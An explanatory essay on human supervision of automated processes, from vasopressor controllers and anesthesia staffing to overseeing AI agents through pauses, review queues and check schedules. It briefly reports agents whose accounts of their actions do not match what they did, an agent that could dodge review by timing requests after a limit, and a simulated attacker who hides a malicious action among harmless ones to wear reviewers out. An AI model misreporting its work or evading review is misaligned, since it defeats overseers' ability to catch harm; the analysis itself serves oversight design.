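A patient's blood pressure can fall quickly, so a design that waits for a person can delay urgent treatment. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) review systems that automatically adjust norepinephrine and similar drugs. They describe human supervision as a matter of degree. Some systems only suggest a dose, semi-closed loops need the clinician's confirmation, and others adjust the dose unless the clinician overrides them.

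Clinicians working by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond after blood pressure becomes too low. Automatic systems that measure pressure through a catheter in an artery take 10 to 30 seconds from detecting a change to producing an effect. If such a system takes 20 seconds and a clinician needs another minute to confirm each change, the response takes four times as long. In some studies, patients' blood pressure was too low for less than 2% of the time with automatic control, compared with 12 to 26% with manual control. Requiring confirmation could reduce that benefit.

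Felippe and colleagues accept that more autonomy also makes the out-of-the-loop problem more likely. Yet the studies they reviewed often describe takeover delays without measuring them, so nobody can say how much of the benefit a slow takeover would cancel out. Serious failures may be too rare to study in a small trial, but loose or disturbed sensors are common enough that the data should not be hard to collect. In one early study, failed measurements interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the blood pressure cuff, and researchers could have timed the response in each case.

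The review recommends that hospitals decide in advance who watches the system, what should trigger a manual takeover and how staff will record it. It also recommends that studies report how often and why clinicians overrode the system, and how long they took to respond to alarms.

More sophisticated automation may not reduce the number of takeovers. One system that controlled blood pressure in women giving birth took account of how fast the pressure was changing, so that it could react sooner to a fall. Its median error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the simpler version. The finger sensor was too noisy, and the system probably responded to noise as if it were a real change in pressure. An anesthesiologist taking over from it would also find the recent doses harder to interpret.

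### When "stop" is the wrong command

If an anesthesiologist distrusts the controller that adjusts a patient's norepinephrine and presses "stop", the automatic adjustments should stop but the drug should keep running at a fixed rate. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so if the button also stopped the pump, the blood pressure of a patient who depends on the drug could collapse before anyone set up a manual infusion. A separate control should stop the drug itself, in case the patient is getting far too much.

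When the pump is switched to a fixed rate, a rate from before the readings became doubtful is a better starting point than the latest one. If a faulty sensor showed a false low pressure before it failed completely, the controller may already have raised the dose, and freezing the pump at its latest rate would continue the overdose.

A stop control also has to work immediately, and the person has to know that it worked. Felippe and colleagues describe communication failures between controllers and pumps that delayed or prevented dose changes. After someone presses the stop button, the screen should show "stopping" until the pump confirms that it has stopped, because the pump may never have received the command. A stop control for an AI agent can cut off the agent's access at the database or email server, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop or the program that runs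 it has frozen.

People are more willing to stop a process if they can easily start it again. Herrmann contrasts an emergency stop, which shuts a system down and may require a slow and costly restart, with an intervention that suspends the system but keeps it ready in the background. If the only choice is an emergency stop, people tend to let a doubtful process run. A pause makes it easier to act on a suspicion, which matters because a supervisor who has not been actively involved often has only a suspicion at first.

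Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers whose brake assistant sometimes brakes unnecessarily when cars join the highway in front of them. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on, which leaves them unprotected. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it is active again. This suits a safety device, because the greater danger is that it stays off. Resuming automatically would be risky for an agent that someone paused because it was deleting the wrong files. It could start deleting again while that person is still investigating, so it should stay paused until someone restarts it.

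Herrmann also ranks interventions by how much mental effort they require. Pausing a process until a situation has passed requires the least. Taking over by hand is harder, and temporarily changing a threshold or rule is harder still, because the person has to predict the effect. Interventions that affect several connected processes are the most demanding. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan actions, and Herrmann has not tested it on users. Still, it suggests a reasonable order for the controls. If a process has a safe state to pause in, someone who has just returned to it can safely pause it long before they understand it well enough to change its rules.

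### Interrupting AI agents

Data that Anthropic published in February 2026 show that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This looks like a move from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole.

A higher interruption rate could be a good sign, since experienced users may recognize sooner that an agent has misunderstood them. A simpler explanation is that some interruptions replace refusals. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. A higher rate also doesn't show that people interrupt in time. A user may stop the agent because they dislike its coding style, or because it has just deleted something they needed. To find out whether this supervision prevents harm, Anthropic would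 have to measure how often users catch truly harmful actions.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database after copying it. A user stops it after 6,200 records. Neither database is complete, and if the company's website keeps using the old one, most customers will seem to have no account. The agent should finish or undo moving the current record before it stops. The website also needs a fallback, such as checking both databases and refusing changes until someone has fixed the problem.

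The user then needs much the same information as an anesthesiologist whose pump has switched to a fallback mode. The entries below are invented examples.

| What the person needs to know | Anesthesia pump | Agent moving customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Why the automation stopped | The brain sensor came loose | The user pressed "pause" |
| What it has done | Gave 120 milligrams of propofol in the past hour | Moved 6,200 of 10,000 records |
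| What is unfinished | The last dose has not taken full effect | One record is in both databases |
| What happens if nobody acts | The pump continues at a fixed rate | Customers can view their accounts but not change them |
| What it must learn before resuming | Any doses given by hand | Any records that staff have changed |

As with approval requests, the entries in such a display should come from the databases and the log of completed actions, not from the agent's summary.

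While the agent is paused, an employee may correct a customer's address in one of the databases. If the agent then resumes from its old list, it may overwrite the correction or copy the same record twice. Before resuming, it should compare the list with the current databases and ask the user about any record that has changed since the pause.

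## How many automated processes one person can supervise

The user who paused the agent moving customer records was supervising only that agent. Many developers now run several agents at once, and an anesthesiologist may be responsible for up to four operating rooms. When someone supervises several processes, their response time for one includes the time they need to finish or put aside what they are doing for another.

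### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposes estimating fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

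number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's help. During those ten minutes, the person can help five other robots for two minutes each, so the formula gives a total of six robots per person.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time (how long it can work without attention), which raises the fan-out (how many robots one person can operate at once) without getting more work done. They also noted that each extra robot makes the others harder to handle, because the person has to remember what all of them were doing.

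The formula also assumes that every robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time:

number supervised = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits two minutes for attention, the result drops from 6 to 3.5, which is 10 / (2 + 2) + 1. Cummings and Mitchell regard even this as an upper limit. Six robots that each need two minutes of attention out of every twelve keep the person busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would limit the person to four robots, even if none ever had to wait.

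One experiment measured how long simulated military drones waited for attention when 12 people each supervised four of them. The delays averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that the drone needed anything. Including these delays lowered the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction came with a veto design, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But if most of the waiting comes from not noticing, a clear signal that a process needs help may raise a person's capacity more than faster controls would.

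### Why averages mislead

Suppose that each process needs a person 20% of the time. On average, four of them take up 80% of one person's day, which sounds feasible. But their needs will sometimes overlap. If each of n processes needs attention for a share p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at a given moment is

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

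| Processes | Average demand on one person | Two or more need help at once | Three or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4% | never |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 100% | 26% | 6% |

A process that needs a person's attention for two minutes in every ten has a neglect time of eight minutes. When one person supervises two such processes, both need attention at once for about 19 minutes of an eight-hour day. With four, two or more need attention at once for nearly an hour and a half, yet the fan-out formula would allow five.

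Real processes are rarely independent. If two processes each need help 20% of the time, they overlap 4% of the time if they are independent, but 20% if they always need help at the same moments. This can happen because they start together or depend on the same thing. For example, ten agents that use one database may all need help when it fails.

### Two or three operating rooms at once

In many American hospitals, a nurse anesthetist or trainee stays with each patient while an anesthesiologist supervises several rooms. The anesthesiologist comes in for the critical phases, such as putting the patient to sleep and removing the breathing tube.

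Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia to calculate how often critical phases would coincide. They counted a lapse when critical phases outnumbered anesthesiologists for at least five minutes. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room.

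At least one lapse in supervision would have occurred on 35% of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. The number of simultaneous critical phases peaked at or before 8 a.m. on at least 96% of days, because the first operations all start at about the same time.

Lapses would have been very rare if each room's needs had been independent of the others'. Suppose again that each room needs an anesthesiologist 20% of the time. With 24 rooms and 12 anesthesiologists who cover for each other, more than 12 rooms would need someone at once only about 0.02% of the time. The risk of a lapse therefore depends much more on the start of the day than on the average workload.

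Officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that the study calculated what would happen without staggered starts, whereas in practice anesthesiologists decide which operations to begin first. They also thought the word "lapse" treated two very different situations as the same. A few minutes' delay in putting a patient to sleep may inconvenience the surgeon, but a patient whose condition is deteriorating is in danger if nobody can come.

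Epstein and Dexter accepted that their results concerned delays, and they had separated routine steps from dangerous vital signs, which accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes. The 35% is therefore best read as the share of days on which someone would have had to wait, usually for a routine step. An awake patient can wait safely but one who is short of oxygen can't, so how many processes one person can supervise depends on which of them can safely wait.

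*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) studied 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals. When the anesthesiologist was covering more than one and up to two overlapping operations, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication. The rate was 5.25% with two to three operations and 5.75% with three to four. If the extra operations caused the whole difference between 5.06% and 5.75%, they harmed about one patient in 145.

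The study can't show that heavier workloads caused the complications. The researchers matched patients on recorded factors such as their health, the type of operation and the hospital, but hospitals don't record everything that matters. For example, an anesthesiologist may cover four rooms on a day when the hospital is short of nurses, and that shortage could cause some of the complications. The study could also understate the harm if schedulers give anesthesiologists fewer rooms when a patient looks fragile in ways the records miss. The researchers averaged the number of overlapping operations over each patient's surgery, so nobody can tell whether complications followed moments when two patients needed the anesthesiologist at once. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that others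 need to replicate the finding.

### A control tower for operating rooms

A second team can also extend supervision by watching many rooms from a distance. Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis set up an Anesthesiology Control Tower, where an anesthesiologist and a few colleagues followed dozens of operations on screens. They reviewed the plans for riskier patients, filtered automatic alerts and contacted the operating room when they thought something needed attention.

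*An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot trial, ACTFAST-3, which included 26,254 patients. Each day the researchers randomly assigned operating rooms to receive the tower's advice or not. The advice made no difference to how many patients ended surgery too cold, or to how many diabetic patients ended it with high blood sugar, though staff measured diabetic patients' blood sugar somewhat more often.

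The larger trial, TECTONICS, covered 71,927 surgeries. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.8% of patients in each group died within 30 days. Rates of respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium did not differ significantly either.

One explanation is that the tower's staff seldom contacted clinicians. In ACTFAST-3, they contacted 12.6% of the rooms assigned to them and reported changing the treatment in 4.6%. The software produced about 126,000 alerts over the pilot, or roughly 200 for every patient whose treatment changed. In TECTONICS, the tower's staff reviewed a third of their cases but delivered alerts for only 2,044 of 35,302 patients. At the average risk of death, about 37 of those 2,044 patients would have died. Even if the alerts had prevented a fifth of these deaths,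 a difference of seven would have been too small to detect between groups with more than 600 deaths each.

The people in the room also already knew about many of the problems, because a clinician stood beside each patient with the same monitor readings. This was in a teaching hospital during working hours. King and colleagues suggest that a tower might be more useful at night or where staff are stretched.

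The tower's staff could also only advise, by telephone or message, and couldn't change a drug dose themselves. In a sample of contacts from TECTONICS, clinicians followed about half of the recommendations. The pharmacists in the warfarin trial had a similar problem when they could only telephone.

The trials may have missed some benefit. The same anesthesiologists worked in both groups of rooms and may have applied the tower's advice in both. The tower also contacted rooms in the comparison group if a patient was in immediate danger, so the trials could not measure the value of its most urgent calls. Still, both trials added remote supervision to rooms that kept their usual staff, so they provide no evidence that a remote team could replace some of those staff.

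### Several AI agents at once

Software developers are finding similar limits. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and one had delegated small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. Participants most often missed agents' questions and errors, and some returned to an agent to find it had been stuck for a while.

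The number of agents a person can keep busy may be much larger than the number they can supervise safely. An agent that waits for an answer wastes time but does no harm, while one that has misunderstood its task and doesn't ask can keep going. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this second case unless the person sets aside time to check.

Even a person who checks may not check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and looked at the results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects on some tasks than on others.

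Interaction time should therefore include the time needed for a check that could reveal a mistake. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes at a time. The formula gives 16 agents if the user spends two minutes glancing at the result, but only four if the user spends ten minutes checking it properly.

A better display may make checks faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that used the shorter checking time in the formula would assign more agents to each person, and might miss more errors in total.

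Long and colleagues tested a tool that helps developers plan parallel work and shows which agents need attention. With it, sixteen developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised, on average, one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were short, so the study can't show how people would cope after a full day.

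### Attention as a budget

Several papers from 2026 treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource that a company has to allocate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic condition:

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewer time available

Two reviewers with five hours each can give ten minutes to each of 60 outputs. If the agents produce 100, each output gets six minutes or a backlog builds up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that reduce their time for each application. Those patents are less likely to be valid.

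One response is to send people only the cases that most need judgment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, two-thirds of which required approval or blocking. A program scored the risk of each action and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was shown until it reached a set number of reviews. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

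| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing only some of the actions was safer than reviewing all of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part. The Claude Code experiment gives the assumption some support, since its testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the shape of the decline is a guess. The table's best shares of actions to review are also specific to a set of unusually risky actions. The best share is probably much lower in ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless.

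Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the program sent the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A cautious policy of asking the reviewer about nearly every action can therefore make attacks easier.

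*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating review queue length as part of the design when deciding how readily to flag items for review. It cites a result in which targeted review caught about 15% more of the real problems than reviewing everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The paper has no measurements of its own on reviewers' time or missed defects, so the benefit in daily work is uncertain.

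Suppose a reviewer has three hours a day and needs six minutes for a proper check. That allows 30 reviews. If the agents take 3,000 actions a day, the reviewer can check 1% of them. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, false alarms alone would number about 60 a day, twice what the reviewer can handle. The company then has to improve the monitor, hire another reviewer, restrict what the agents can do, or run fewer of them. It also has to decide what happens to requests that exceed the daily limit. If the action is irreversible, the agent should wait until the next day, because otherwise it could avoid review by making the request after the limit is reached.

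The choice of agent also affects how much review is needed, and this can differ widely even between agents with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 extra reviews, or 16 hours at ten minutes each.

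### Staggering, triage and a second supervisor

When several processes need attention at once because they start together, staggering the starts can help without adding staff. Epstein and Dexter estimated the effect by excluding the critical phases up to 8 a.m. With three rooms per anesthesiologist, the share of days with a lapse fell from 99% to 14%, but rose to 62% when they included the staff needed to cover lunch and other breaks. With two rooms, it was 2% even with breaks. Staggering therefore made two rooms manageable, but three would still have required extra staff in the middle of the day.

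A developer can stagger agents by starting them at different times and scheduling database changes so that no two happen at once. Staggering doesn't help when a shared failure, such as a database outage, stops all the agents together. For that, each agent needs a safe state in which it can wait until the supervisor can attend to it.

When several processes need help at once, the supervisor must choose an order. Suppose one agent has been waiting half an hour for an answer to a harmless question. A second will make a wrong payment in ten minutes, and a third will overwrite customer records in four. Each takes three minutes to deal with. A supervisor who takes them in that order finishes with the third agent after nine minutes, five minutes too late. Starting with the nearest deadline stops both harmful actions and makes the harmless question wait six minutes longer. A dashboard should therefore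 sort requests by the time left before harm rather than by arrival time.

Help with planning can also distract people. In the drone experiment, one version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users spent so much time improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate attention. Cummings and Mitchell found that these operators were not effectively controlling their four drones.

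A second supervisor on call can take over when the first is busy. In the earlier example with four processes, two or more need help at once 18% of the time, which is too many for one person. Two people fall short only when three or more processes need help at once, which happens about 3% of the time. Epstein and Dexter report that a French simulation found a similar benefit from a "floater", an extra anesthesiologist with no rooms of their own. In their own data, lapses fell from 35% of days to 12% when the 24 rooms had about 14 anesthesiologists (one for every 1.7 rooms) instead of 12.

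Unlike the control tower's staff, the person on call must be able to act, so they need access rights before anyone calls them. They also need time to understand a process they haven't been following. Epstein and Dexter acknowledge that a substitute may provide worse care if a patient is complex or the usual anesthesiologist has already discussed the plan at length. Several supervisors can share one person on call only if their busiest times differ. If they all start work at 8 a.m., they may all call at once.

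## Deciding where a pause is worth its delay

A supervisor who answers one request makes the others wait. Even a single pause takes up a reviewer's time, holds up actions that were fine and stops some of them by mistake. A designer can weigh these costs against the harm that the pause prevents:

pause for review if p × c × L > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of good actions wrongly stopped

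Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops), and L is the loss prevented by stopping a harmful action. The costs are averages per reviewed action.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful, each harmful action costs $50,000, and each review costs $4, including the delay. Without review, the average loss is $50 per action. This example ignores wrongly stopped actions. The catch rates below come from the Claude Code experiment, and the other numbers are assumptions.

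| Who reviews | Catch rate | Loss prevented per review | Gain after paying $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, on average | 13.6% | $6.80 | $2.80 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $2.50 | −$1.50 |
| Automatic check | 89% | $44.50 | $40.50 |

The same pause can be worthwhile early in a session and wasteful later, even if the action and the danger are unchanged. With these numbers, a review is worthwhile only if the catch rate is above 8%. A company that knows roughly when its reviewers fall below that rate can stop asking them or send the requests to someone who has just started work. The table probably understates the advantage of the automatic check, because the check takes up nobody's time.

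If a company adds a person to an automatic check, it should count only the harmful actions that the person catches and the check misses. In the experiment these were six of 1,053, or about 0.6%. At that rate, each $4 human review would prevent an average loss of about 28 cents.

Stopping harmless actions can also make a review cost more than it saves. If a reviewer refuses 5% of harmless actions and each refusal causes $100 of extra work, that adds about $5 to the average cost of a review. The total is then $9, which is more than the $6.80 the average tester saves.

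The rule works best when applied to one kind of action at a time. If all the harmful actions are deletions, and deletions are 2% of the agent's actions, then one deletion in 20 is harmful. Reviewing a deletion prevents an average loss of $340 even at the 13.6% catch rate, while reviewing other actions prevents none. The company can also reduce L. If a backup turns a $50,000 loss into a $2,000 repair, reviewing the average action prevents a loss of only 27 cents, so it may be better to pay for the backup and drop the pause.

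### When each minute of waiting costs more

In an emergency, a second minute of delay may do more harm than the first. Suppose an agent guards an office network against malicious software. When it flags a computer as infected, it can disconnect the machine at once or ask a person first. One flag in five is a false alarm, and disconnecting a healthy computer wastes $500 of someone's work. A reviewer who catches 90% of the false alarms saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $500, or $90 per review.

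If the infection is real, however, the number of infected computers doubles every two minutes, and each one costs $2,000 to repair. A two-minute review lets the infection reach a second computer. Four in five detections are real, so that delay costs $1,600 on average. The agent should disconnect the computer immediately and let a person reconnect it later if the alarm was false.

An estimate based on the average review time can also miss most of the cost of a delay. Suppose that nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes ten minutes because the reviewer is away. The average is 2.8 minutes, and a delay of that length would cost about $3,300 if the infection is real. But in ten minutes the infection spreads from one computer to 32, at a cost of $62,000, so the average cost is about $8,000. If a company still wants a person to look first, it needs a short time limit after which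 the agent disconnects the machine anyway.

### When the loss is catastrophic or unknown

A company often can't say what a leaked database or a wrong drug order would cost, but it can calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a pause. If one in every 1,000 actions is harmful, review catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, and each review costs $4, the pause is worthwhile when a harmful action would cost more than about $29,400. Judging whether a leak would cost more than that is much easier than estimating the exact figure.

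By the same calculation, a pause to guard against a $10 million loss becomes worthwhile once the chance of harm reaches about one in 340,000. Most companies' records are too short to show that their agent's risk is lower than that, so these companies should assume that the pause is worth its $4 cost.

An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't make up the loss on later good days. A company may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance. Many people would refuse to put a price on a death at all, so a hospital may prefer to set a maximum acceptable chance of harm.

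Even a pause that is clearly worthwhile may not provide enough protection. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action causes a $10 million loss, the average loss is $10,000 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions prevents $1,360 of that, leaving $8,640. For such actions, the company needs a stronger safeguard, such as keeping a separate backup, blocking the action, or removing the agent's access.

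### Order entry and deaths at a children's hospital

The four patients who waited for a drug in the warfarin trial came to no harm. The result was much worse at a Pittsburgh children's hospital that replaced handwritten orders with clinical order entry in 2002. Han and colleagues (2005) studied children who arrived there from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died.

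The hospital slowed its staff down without meaning to. They had been able to order drugs while a child was still on the way, but the new software accepted no orders until the child had arrived and someone had registered them. An order that had taken a few seconds by hand now took about ten clicks and one to two minutes, so ten orders for a very sick child could occupy a doctor for 10 to 20 minutes. The hospital had also moved urgent drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy.

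Two other studies of intensive care units for children found no such increase. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* summarizes both. In Seattle, Del Beccaro and colleagues found that mortality fell from 4.2% in the 13 months before order entry to 3.46% in the 13 months after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Keene and colleagues estimated the odds of death after order entry at 0.71 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.57), so the true effect could have been a large benefit or a considerable harm. At Stanford's children's hospital, Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths across the hospital fell by about a fifth after order entry began.

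The Seattle team credited careful design, preparation and support. Ready-made sets of orders for intensive care, which Pittsburgh lacked at the start, let a doctor place many common orders together. Stanford had adapted the commercial software to its own needs. It introduced order entry about two years after the Pittsburgh paper appeared, so it could learn from what had gone wrong there.

All four studies compared periods before and after a change, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of each result. Pittsburgh's five months fell largely in winter, when children may have different illnesses. Han and colleagues also looked only at transferred children, who were probably the least able to wait, while the Stanford figure covers every patient. Still, the Pittsburgh delays are specific enough to explain how order entry could have killed children there and not elsewhere. Timing only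 an approval step would have missed most of what went wrong in Pittsburgh, so a hospital that adds one for AI-drafted orders should time the most urgent order it handles from when someone decides on the drug until the patient receives it.

### Where to check a long task

If an agent's mistakes only waste time, L is the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates where to place checks in a long task to minimize the total time.

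The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first wrong one, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, the list of actions showed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

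In the model, a user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes n steps later. If every step has the same accuracy q and takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task is

C + q^n × T(i + n) + Σ q^(m−1) × (1 − q) × [m × D + F + (n − m + 1) × R + T(i + m − 1)]

where the sum (Σ) runs over m from 1 to n. The user always spends C seconds on the check. With probability q^n, all n steps are right and the task goes on from there. Otherwise the first mistake is in the m-th step since the last check. The user then inspects m steps at D seconds each and spends F seconds explaining the correction. The agent redoes the wrong step and all later ones up to the check, at R seconds each. T(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end. A program finds it by starting at the end of the task and working backwards, trying every possible place for the next check. The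 full version lets accuracy and timing differ from step to step.

One of the paper's simulations is a 16-step image-editing task in which a check takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing a step takes ten. If the agent makes a mistake in the second step and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If the user checks after every fourth step, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. This saves 120 seconds, much more than the extra checks take.

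The best number of checks depends heavily on the accuracy of each step. In the model, when accuracy is 70% or less, it is best to check after nearly every step. The best number falls quickly as accuracy rises above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. Fewer checks are also better when each one takes longer. If some steps are much less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around those steps.

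Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit depended on when the mistake happened:

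| Position of the mistake | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Every task in this comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would contain no mistakes, and in those the extra checks could only add time. The average saving in real use would therefore be smaller than 13.54%, and smaller still with a more accurate agent. Participants spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent. Someone who does other work while waiting gains less from a shorter wait and loses more from each interruption.

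Every check in the model is also perfect, so a user who has confirmed a step looks for mistakes only in later ones. In practice, people approve many bad actions, and a mistake that gets past one check becomes harder to find because the user believes that part of the work is correct.

The model's most serious omission for preventing harm is that it measures every mistake by the time needed to redo the work, even though redoing work can't undo a permanent deletion or an email to the wrong person. For an agent that is 99% accurate at each of 16 steps, the model would place a single check at the end. About 15% of such tasks contain a mistake, and if that mistake is a deletion, the check comes too late. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. A designer could place those checks first, using p × c × L,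 and then use the model to schedule the others. An agent booking a trip would then always ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket, while its accuracy would determine how often it asks during the search.

### Loosening checks as evidence accumulates

Nobody knows a new system's error rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest beginning with a cautious estimate and updating it after every success or failure, so that checks become rarer if the agent proves reliable. Utah is trying a similar approach with prescriptions.

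On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the software chooses from a list of preapproved creams and other topical drugs. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to about 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them all afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample.

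Reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians, reviews at least weekly, and a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. A patient given the wrong cream might use it for one day before anyone notices if reviews are daily, or for seven if they are weekly.

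To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions can expose a system that is often wrong, but they reveal little about rare harm.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
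| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If none of n patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rate could be as high as 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Both figures assume that someone would notice the harm. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to measure agreement precisely, but it reveals side effects only if someone followed the patients afterwards.

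Agreement is easier to measure, though 100 patients is a small sample for that too. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The figure also depends on how carefully the physicians check. If they notice only half of the unsuitable prescriptions, 5% disagreement means that 10% are unsuitable. The company says that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so physicians could get into the habit of agreeing, and that habit could produce the agreement rate that allows the company to loosen the checks.

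Even so, loosening them may be right for acne creams, because the loss from a mistake is usually small. Suppose 4% of prescriptions are unsuitable, each of these costs the patient $100 in irritated skin and lost time, and a $10 review catches 80% of them. A review then prevents an average loss of $3.20, well below its cost. The early reviews are still worth doing because they also show how often the AI is wrong, a benefit the decision rule leaves out. The pilot excludes oral drugs. For one of these, the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, 500 patients without an accident would be far too little evidence to justify the same change.

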